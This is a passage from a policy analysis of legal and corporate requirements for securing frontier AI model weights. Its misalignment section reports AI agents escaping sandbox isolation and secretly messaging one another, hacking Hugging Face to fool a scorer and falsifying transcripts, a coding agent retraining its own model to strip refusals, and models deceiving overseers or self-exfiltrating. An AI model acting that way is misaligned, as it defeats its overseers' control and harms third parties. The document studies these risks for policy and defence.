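The case for SL5 also assumes that a government would be willing to mount RAND's top class of operation. Such an operation costs up to $1 billion, which may be more than the model cost to develop. No government would spend that much just to save on training, but one might if it could not get enough chips to train an equivalent model, or if it expected a few months' advantage to decide a military contest. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's expectations therefore has strong reason to demand SL5, but there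 is little reason to do so if AI is an important but ordinary technology.

Even Aschenbrenner did not think companies needed the strictest measures immediately. He believed China's leaders were not yet convinced of AGI's importance, so American security only had to stay ahead of China's actual efforts. By that reasoning, companies should bring current leading models to SL4 and have SL5 ready before a model can do most AI research by itself. Judging by OpenAI's figures, they may have little time to do this.

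### Sabotage and insiders

A rival can also close the gap by slowing the leader down. Arnold cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which describes attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and warns that Chinese-made components could give attackers a way in. A saboteur could also act less visibly, by poisoning the training data or tampering with the weights so that a model fails or misbehaves when a military relies on it. Limits on outgoing data do not stop an attacker from sending something in.

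Pentagon procurement rules are starting to reflect this wider concern. Section 1513 of the December 2025 defence act orders a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that once the framework is ready, the Pentagon must write it into its rules for contractors. A Senate bill, S. 4656 (text on GovInfo), includes the theft or exfiltration of weights in its list of "covered incidents" at companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier models.

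Insiders worry this camp because they already have access and a state can recruit, pressure or place them. Aschenbrenner points to a Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI secrets. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. This method worked for the know-how in those files but would not work for terabytes of weights. However, an insider with the right permissions could do comparable damage by weakening the controls around the weights.

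### Has China needed stolen weights?

China has made rapid progress without any publicly confirmed theft of American weights, so some observers doubt that theft matters much. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a Strange Loop Canon blog post replying to the writer Scott Alexander, accepts that stopping espionage might help the United States, but only if espionage or stolen weights were driving Chinese innovation. The post says this "definitely does not seem to be the case" now. It adds that companies already protect weights as assets worth billions, though it would not object to stronger protection.

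This is a good objection to anyone who attributes China's current position to stolen weights. Chinese companies have capable researchers and can learn from published work and by distillation. The objection also weakens the case for guarding today's models, because a rival that can catch up by itself in a few months gains only those months by stealing the weights.

The camp replies that its argument concerns future models. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that the weights of the time were hardly worth stealing, so the lack of an important theft since then does not contradict him. This reply could become an excuse for never being wrong, but it implies a testable prediction that the value of a stolen model should rise with the share of AI research it can do. That share is rising quickly. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up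 from less than 1% in February, on an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that growth stalls well short of full automation, theft will still gain a rival only a few months, and SL5 will be hard to justify on national-security grounds. If it continues, companies that wait for proof that weights are worth stealing will start protecting them years too late.

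## The misalignment case: security contains the model and buys time

The misalignment-focused camp doubts that a model does what its user wants. The misuse and national-security cases both assume that it does, so for them the danger depends on who the user is. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and nobody can yet reliably confirm that the resulting goals are the ones they intended. Even a well-meaning owner could therefore lose control of a capable model. For this camp, guarding the weights keeps such a model away from less careful owners and gives its developer time to work on safety. It may also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere.

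### A thief may be less careful than the developer

Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, set out the worry about careless owners in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024). He pointed out that most plans for handling a possibly misaligned model depend on a cautious developer. In one approach, AI control, the developer tries to get useful work from a model it does not trust, for instance by restricting what the model can do and checking its output. OpenAI's plan at the time was to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research. The same systems could also do research that makes AI more capable, so the plan works only if their owner chooses to use them for safety.

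A government or company that steals a model probably feels pressure to catch up. Ladish therefore expected thieves to skip the precautions, and perhaps to scale the model up or retrain it in dangerous ways.

Theft could be dangerous even if the thief means no harm, because it adds another party that could lose control of the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful developer has a 2% chance of losing control and a thief has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 12%. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the least careful party accounts for most of the risk.

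OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test that gives this argument some support. The test measured how often OpenAI's models attack computer systems outside their assigned task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and its usual surrounding software. Neither is part of the weights, so a stolen copy could behave much worse than the commercial product even if the thief didn't retrain it. However, a careful thief could easily write similar instructions, and Ladish's claim that thieves would be careless is inferred from their likely motives, not from any known case.

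Some thieves might be careful. An intelligence agency would probably run a stolen model on an isolated network to keep the theft secret, which would also help contain the model. A rival only a few months behind would soon have had a similar model anyway, perhaps with the same faults, so the theft would only bring the danger forward. The argument is strongest when a thief obtains a model far more capable than any it has learned to handle. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short research agenda, gives an extreme example in which a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls and loses control of the resulting superintelligence.

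### Time for safety work, and the incentive problem

A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can pause to fix a problem without being overtaken. If a rival has stolen its weights, the developer could lose that lead by pausing. This camp therefore values a lead mainly because it gives developers time for safety work, though its members disagree about whether securing weights slows a race or speeds it up.

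OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 show what a developer can do with such time. After its models broke into another company's systems in July, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. But it paused only after a serious incident, so this is weak evidence that a developer with a comfortable lead would slow down by choice.

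Ladish doubted that companies would pay for the security this plan needs. He thought leading AI companies needed SL5, since the most capable states were likely to make them priority targets. Commercial self-interest might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, because weights are valuable property. But he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years. What Ladish called the incentive problem is that a company that spent this much would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

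The developer most willing to pay for security may lose its lead by doing so, which is a problem for anyone who hopes a cautious developer will stay ahead. A legal requirement helps by imposing the cost on every company it covers. This gives the camp a reason to prefer law to voluntary promises, although the requirement doesn't address competitors in countries without such a law.

Ladish acknowledged that his cost figure was a guess, and his assessment of the companies, most of which he put between SL2 and SL3, is now almost three years old. He used the F-35 fighter to illustrate that even strong incentives to protect secrets may not be enough. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, yet Chinese hackers obtained many of its designs, partly through less secure contractors.

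Like Aschenbrenner, Ladish concluded that companies could not reach SL5 without the government. Only a state can test defences the way a hostile state would attack them, including by trying to place spies on the staff. But he noted that the NSA and FBI had been hacked and that most of the best defensive engineers worked for technology companies. He also worried about a government gaining exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He therefore favoured a partnership between government and companies, though he had no detailed plan for one.

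### The model as an insider

Although a model consists of its weights, a running model does not automatically have access to the file that stores them. It produces text, and it can also issue commands if its developer has connected it to tools. To self-exfiltrate, it would have to use those commands to reach the file and send a copy elsewhere, much as a dishonest employee would.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) develops the comparison with employees. It defines an insider risk as someone with authorised access whose actions could damage national security, intentionally or not. The definition doesn't depend on whether a model can want anything. Models increasingly have this kind of access. The US military has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users.

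Pistillo and colleagues report that models in research settings have shown early forms of sabotage, blackmail, unauthorised disclosure and self-exfiltration. Some have also gained access they were not given or deceived their overseers. The evidence includes *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate*, a 2026 paper that Ladish co-wrote. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models may not behave this way in ordinary use, because researchers designed many of the tests to provoke bad behaviour.

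Pistillo and colleagues also found that most US insider-risk frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the frameworks may not cover AI models. A weight security requirement could have the same gap. A developer might satisfy a clause on insider threats by vetting its staff, while its AI agents kept broad access to the systems around the weights. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that hold even if testing and monitoring fail. Their advice is for government agencies and contractors, but it applies equally well to AI companies, whose own models now write code and monitor training runs.

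### Which protections work against both

Many protections work the same way whether a person or a model is behind an account, but others address only one of them.

| Protection | Against a human thief | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the removal of a very large file | Same effect |
| Least privilege | Keeps most accounts away from the weights | Same effect, if it covers the model's accounts |
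| Logging | Helps to detect and investigate theft, and deters staff | Helps to detect misbehaviour, but may not deter it |
| Staff vetting, guards and locks | Make it harder to recruit insiders or steal equipment | Little direct effect |
| Monitoring the model's written reasoning | Little effect | May reveal a plan before the model carries it out |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access their task requires. It helps against a bribed engineer, a spy with a stolen password and a misbehaving agent. But agents are more useful when they can reach more systems, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to relax the rule for them.

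Logs of who did what can deter an employee, who may be afraid of being caught, but there is no good reason to expect a model to have that fear. Logs of a model's actions are useful mainly if someone reads them soon enough to intervene and the model cannot alter them.

A limit on outgoing data also does not prevent changes to weights that stay in place. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine software-maintenance task, retrained and replaced the open-weight model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or change a model. The experiments also showed that such training could remove learned refusals. A requirement meant to address misalignment therefore has to control who can change the weights as well as who can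 copy them.

RAND's security levels assume human attackers, and it is unclear how well they apply to this threat. *Securing AI from exfiltration* proposes a project to work out how a model might self-exfiltrate under SL3 and SL4 controls. Until someone does that work, a company that has reached SL4 against spies cannot assume it is equally safe from its own models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

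The clearest real case of models getting past a developer's barriers came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a test in which models attack a piece of software through a specified flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The company had reduced its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

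Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents used previously unknown flaws in supporting software to get onto the internet, and they also found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A few agents refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

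OpenAI (2026) at first reported that the models were seeking the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the models attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. The models had already worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. A security executive quoted by Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, said that "the models did not need malicious intent to cause harm".

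According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. Agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

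OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team saw some of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it need not be stopped. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told the agents to use only the specified flaw.

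The incident was not a case of self-exfiltration, because the agents were trying to pass a test and neither company lists model weights among the things they took. It also does not show whether the models would have copied themselves if they had a reason to, because the independent investigation did not cover whether they would do worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI says the cluster the agents took over supported its virtual machines, which leaves open how close they came to any weights.

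The incident does show that models can defeat isolation their developer had tested and trusted, without anyone telling them to escape. A model with some reason to obtain its weights might show the same persistence, but it would have to move much more data. One private file the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte set of weights.

Slowing the removal of weights helps only if somebody notices in time. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to respond. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would have taken only slightly longer than that to transfer. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight and already knowing what to look for, that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

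Wijk and colleagues found that agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, apparently as experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. If both are right, OpenAI's logs were more reliable than the investigators' transcripts, but the agents' attempts to change records are still a good reason to keep logs where models cannot reach them.

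### Harm from inside a guarded data centre

The incident also supports the main objection to this camp's case, which is that weight security leaves the central problem unsolved because it does not give a model the goals its developer intended. The models harmed another company even though, as far as anyone has reported, their weights stayed where they were. Of the harmful actions that Pistillo and colleagues list, only self-exfiltration requires moving the weights. A misaligned model could leak secrets, blackmail an employee or sabotage research from inside a perfectly guarded data centre. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

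Tight security can even make that problem harder to solve. OpenAI locked down the research model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it to test their explanations of its behaviour. OpenAI told them its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was sensible for a dangerous model, but it limited what anyone could learn about why the model had misbehaved.

The camp replies that secure weights are a precondition for other measures. A developer can shut down, retrain or restrict a model only if it controls every copy. OpenAI could withdraw its research model because it still had the weights. Even then, the company found and stopped another version on 29 July, after staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models was shut down.

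The same applies to proposals for an emergency switch. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, citing the incident. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. The switch would not work on a stolen copy, because the developer would not be running it.

This is a good answer to the claim that weight security is pointless, but it does not justify unlimited spending on it. Keeping control of every copy achieves little if nobody notices that the model is misbehaving, and money spent on SL5 is not available for alignment research. Ladish's best argument for spending it on security was that security, unlike alignment, needs no new fundamental science. The benefit may also be short-lived, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones,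 to reach comparable capabilities soon, and it will have no way to switch those off.

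## What laws and company policies now require

The misuse-focused camp needs at least SL3, the national-security camp wants SL4 or SL5, and the misalignment-focused camp also wants controls on the model itself. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that address weight security, and the European Union has a detailed code of practice. None of these texts specifies a security level, but they all require developers to decide how much protection is enough and put that decision in writing.

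### Three state laws with the same clause

California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), fall on "large frontier developers". These companies had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. One of the ten topics the framework must cover is the company's practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The clause therefore covers tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out.

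New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, repeats the clause word for word but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. A May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), contains the same clause. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* treats January 2027 as the date from which developers must protect their weights. But the clause is part of the framework, which companies need only from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' comparison of the three laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate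 Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside check. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted framework, including security details that the company withholds from the public. The audit tests whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If a company promised to protect only against criminals, the auditor does not have to consider whether it should also have promised to protect against national governments. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, thinks the audit rule may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two.

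Companies that write their own standard have a reason to promise little, because a vague promise is hard to break. The penalties add little pressure. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large frontier developer. New York's penalties were originally ten times as high as they are now. An amendment cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Public embarrassment may worry a large company more than the fine, but only if its framework is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

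The thresholds also leave gaps. A well-funded start-up could train a leading model before it had any product to sell, and the revenue test would exempt it from the weight clause. New York's original law would have covered such a company because it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The computing threshold can also miss very capable models, because developers need fewer operations to build them as training methods improve. Some leading models may already fall below 10^26 operations.

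In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required reasonable protections suited to the risk, including against "advanced persistent threats", the industry term for skilled, patient attackers who often work for states. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires companies to explain and follow their own practices, but doesn't specify which attackers they must protect against.

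### Which thefts a developer must report

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term the same way. Accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without authorisation counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

The injury condition excludes the theft that the national-security camp fears most. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, there might be no injury, or none that anyone could trace to the theft. The developer could then stay within the law without reporting the theft to the state. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered theft or escape of weights when the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had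 occurred.

Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model that tricked its developer and copied its own weights could therefore trigger a report, whereas a spy's theft of the same weights would not trigger one unless it led to injury.

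Legislators may have wanted to spare agencies many minor reports, or to avoid spreading sensitive details about a company's weaknesses. The laws partly address the second concern by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. A narrower reporting condition, such as confirmed copying of a frontier model's weights, would probably produce very few reports.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what adequate protection might involve.

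The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's text as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A developer that rejects the Code must still comply with the Act another way. The European Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

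Commitment 6 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers security. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects given what its models can do. This minimum resembles the range of attackers in SL3, but the Code does not specify how skilled or well funded they might be. A company has to plan for state attackers only if it expects them, though the developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that it does not expect them.

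The Code is much more specific about methods. For unreleased models, signatories should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, with alerts if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt stored weights, hold the keys in a secure chip, and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory;
- authorise each person and program that needs access, and recheck the list at least every six months;
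- run background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access;
- isolate models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

These measures come from several of RAND's levels. Multifactor authentication, which the Code also lists, belongs to SL1. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, but the Code requires it only "as appropriate". A company could adopt the whole list without reaching SL4, because the list does not require RAND's four independent layers of defence. The company can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice.

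The company must include its justification in a report on each model, which it sends to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain how the company's measures meet its Security Goal and how far they follow relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance but does not require companies to use that report's scale. A company needs regular outside security reviews only if it lacks enough expertise of its own.

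The Code goes further than the state laws in two respects. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if no one is hurt. They also promise to stop developing a model if its systemic risks, including those from theft, are unacceptable. A serious security failure could therefore stop a company from training a model as well as from selling it. The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must explain its reasoning to a regulator.

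### The federal position

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Outside defence contracting, federal policy has since relied mostly on cooperation.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 continues this approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. This matches the concerns of the national-security and misuse-focused camps, but the order does not address loss of control. According to the Federal Register text, the director of the NSA decides which models the voluntary sharing scheme covers, based on a classified test of their cyber abilities.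 The scheme's security conditions apply only to models that developers share with the government, so developers that don't take part have no new duty to protect their weights. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it gives no similar instruction about the theft of AI through hacking.

Congress has focused on whether companies may release dangerous models. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block some releases. It would also override state AI laws. Unless the final bill replaces the state requirement to secure model weights, developers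 could have fewer security duties than they do now.

*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes two other bills, which concern AI models and agents already in use. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents, including their security practices. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. By early September, AI bills had made little progress in Congress.

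A power to block releases cannot replace a weight security requirement, because the weights often exist for months before anyone applies to release the model. A model that the government considered too dangerous to release would also be especially attractive to a thief.

### What the companies have promised

Leading companies promised to protect their weights before any state required it. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, told the White House that they would invest in protecting "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, use the same phrase, and SB 53 repeats most of it. The state laws have made this promise a legal duty without making it much more precise.

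METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 company policies published by December 2025. All of them covered weight security except the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. Most of the policies set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and call for stronger security as models approach them. The weight clause in the state laws instead applies to any covered developer's unreleased frontier models, regardless of what they can do.

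The policies of the five companies that matter most here differed considerably at that time:

- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale. Version 3.0 of its framework recommended security around SL2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.
- **Anthropic** specified attackers. Version 2.2 of its policy aimed to protect models above its weapons threshold from criminal groups and most insiders, but not from states that singled out the company.
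- **OpenAI** required security controls during the development of any model that reached its "High" threshold, and further safeguards during development at "Critical", the rating it later gave both Astra models for cyber capability. It did not use RAND's levels.
- **xAI** aimed to stop a motivated attacker who was not working for a state.
- **Meta** planned to restrict access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and to protect the most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

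Google DeepMind was the only one of the five companies to plan for SL4, and only for a model that could automate AI research. The national-security camp would consider most of these promises too weak, while the misuse-focused camp could accept several.

Companies can also weaken their promises. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning those with persistent access to the systems that process weights. It began applying the standard to Claude Opus 4 about a week later. Version 3.0 of the policy, issued in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and drops an earlier pledge to hold back models if the required safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These changes are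 to be expected given Ladish's incentive problem, since a company that keeps an expensive promise alone may fall behind.

SB 53 makes such changes more visible but does not prevent them. A large developer must follow its published framework but can revise it, and must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company could therefore lawfully lower its security target, as long as it explained why and described its practices truthfully.

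### Which camp each measure serves

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers the concerns of two of the three camps. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading its developer's control. A rival state's military or economic gain from a model would not qualify unless that state then used the model to cause such harm. A company could therefore decide how much security state law requires without considering its country's lead over rivals.

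Individual measures can still help a camp whose concerns did not motivate the law. The table lists the main types of measure in the Code, most of which also appear in company policies or RAND's framework.

| Measure | Misuse-focused camp | National-security camp | Misalignment-focused camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Stop a criminal with one stolen password from reaching the weights | Reduce the number of people a foreign service can usefully recruit | Keep a model away from its own weights, if the limits cover AI agents |
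| Insider vetting | Screens out some people who might sell a copy | Finds some foreign ties, but may miss staff recruited later | Little direct benefit |
| Hardware protection | Useful, though criminals usually try easier routes first | Essential against states that can break into ordinary systems | Useful if it also stops the model's tools from reading or changing the weights |
| Sandboxes around models | Limit what an outsider can reach by manipulating a model | Limit the damage if a spy takes over an AI agent | The most direct protection against self-exfiltration |
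| Incident reporting | Warns police and likely targets that a copy without safeguards exists | Tells the government what a rival may now have | Reveals failures of control that other developers could learn from |

Access limits and incident reporting are the most useful measures to all three camps, and access limits cost little at the lower security levels. The case for vetting and hardware protection depends much more on whether the expected attackers include states. Both are also more expensive, and strict vetting could exclude foreign researchers. The camps therefore agree most easily on the cheaper measures, which the misuse-focused camp would want even without the other two camps.

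### Who supported the laws

The state laws passed with large majorities. Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that New York's Senate approved RAISE almost unanimously in June 2025. Its sponsors were mostly Democrats, but the list on BillTrack50 (2025) includes at least one Republican. The Illinois Senate voted 52 to 5 for SB 315, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan".

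These votes are only indirect evidence of support for weight security, because legislators voted on a package that also covered safety tests, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Some industry supporters had another motive. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists urged legislators to follow California and New York to create a "de facto" national standard. A company that already has to meet SB 53 benefits from having the same rules elsewhere, even if it has no strong views about weights.

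A related federal bill has drawn a similar mix of supporters. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Sabin reports that its backers include the security company Palo Alto Networks and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. The bill calls for standards on monitoring AI agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions. It does not regulate how weights are stored, but the logs would help a company detect an agent trying to access them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, which probably makes the bill easier to support.

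Schuett and colleagues asked more directly about security in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023). They surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 proposed practices. One was that a company's information security should grow with the capabilities of its models until it matched that of intelligence agencies. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 proposals, which is evidence that support for strong protection extended beyond the national-security camp. But respondents did not have to weigh security against other goals, so their answers do not show how much cost or delay they would have accepted. The survey was also small and is now more than three years old.

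### A principle without a level

The published texts all say developers should protect their weights, but they differ on how strong the protection should be. Suppose three companies publish frameworks under SB 53. One aims to stop opportunistic hackers, another criminal syndicates, and the third most state operations. These goals roughly match RAND's security levels SL2, SL3 and SL4. All three companies could comply with the law, but an attacker with $1 million, the budget RAND assigns to SL3 attackers, would have a good chance of stealing the first company's weights and a poor chance of stealing the third's.

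Legislators had some good reasons not to choose a security level. RAND's experts disagreed about what the higher levels require, and a list of technical measures in a statute would quickly go out of date, especially now that AI models are changing what attackers can do. But a law can name the attackers a company must plan for and leave the methods open. SB 1047 did this in part. The EU's Security Goal already has the right form, but it lets the company choose the attackers. A regulator would only need to make that choice instead.

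If the requirements named the attacker, the camps would have to settle questions they can avoid under the present wording. If the attacker is a criminal group, companies can do most of the work themselves. If it is a leading state, they will probably need government help, and someone will have to decide who pays and whether foreign researchers can still work on the best models. If attackers include the model itself, companies may have to limit the access that makes their AI agents useful. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and none of the three laws makes clear whether an AI model can be one of the "parties" from whom a developer must protect its weights. Each law does separately require companies to address models that circumvent oversight.

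Whether a requirement this vague passes the no-regret test depends on how a company meets it. A company could comply by keeping a register of every copy of the weights, which would probably pass under all three accounts of AI risk because it costs little and helps against every kind of thief. It could also comply by committing to reach SL5, which might fail under one of those accounts.

The state laws could still come to cover a specific security level without new legislation. Each framework has to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and accepted industry best practices. If a recognised body adopted a standard for SL4, a large developer would have to explain publicly how it had taken that standard into account. The developer could decide not to meet the standard, but it would have to defend a specific decision about nation-state attackers, which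 none of the three laws now requires.

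## How much protection the requirements can buy

Requiring companies to protect their weights from hostile states makes sense only if they can do it at a bearable cost. The most detailed attempt to show how is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The first draft came out in spring 2026. Current or former security executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the NSA contributed, but they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

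### What the SL5 standard requires

The draft assumes an attacker in RAND's strongest class, with expertise years ahead of anything public. It is meant mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, at that point, the company's best models will be worth more for internal research than for customer revenue. The draft covers tampering and sabotage as well as theft. It counts misaligned models as an insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

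The design starts with a network that has no outside connections. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which contain only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers and AI agents work in the wider network and send requests to the enclaves.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that removing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Each company sets its own limit. A company that wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least two years would need a cap of about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of text, per second. A hundred agents each writing 50 words a second would use all of it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest discarding the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only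 high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. A thief could shorten the two years by compressing the weights, though this would make the stolen model somewhat worse.

| Group of controls | Main requirements | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; separate enclaves for weights; two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites | Whether any long-distance link can withstand a leading state |
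| Physical | Shielded rooms based on US intelligence standards; interlocking entry doors; no wireless devices | How far those standards need to change for AI data centres |
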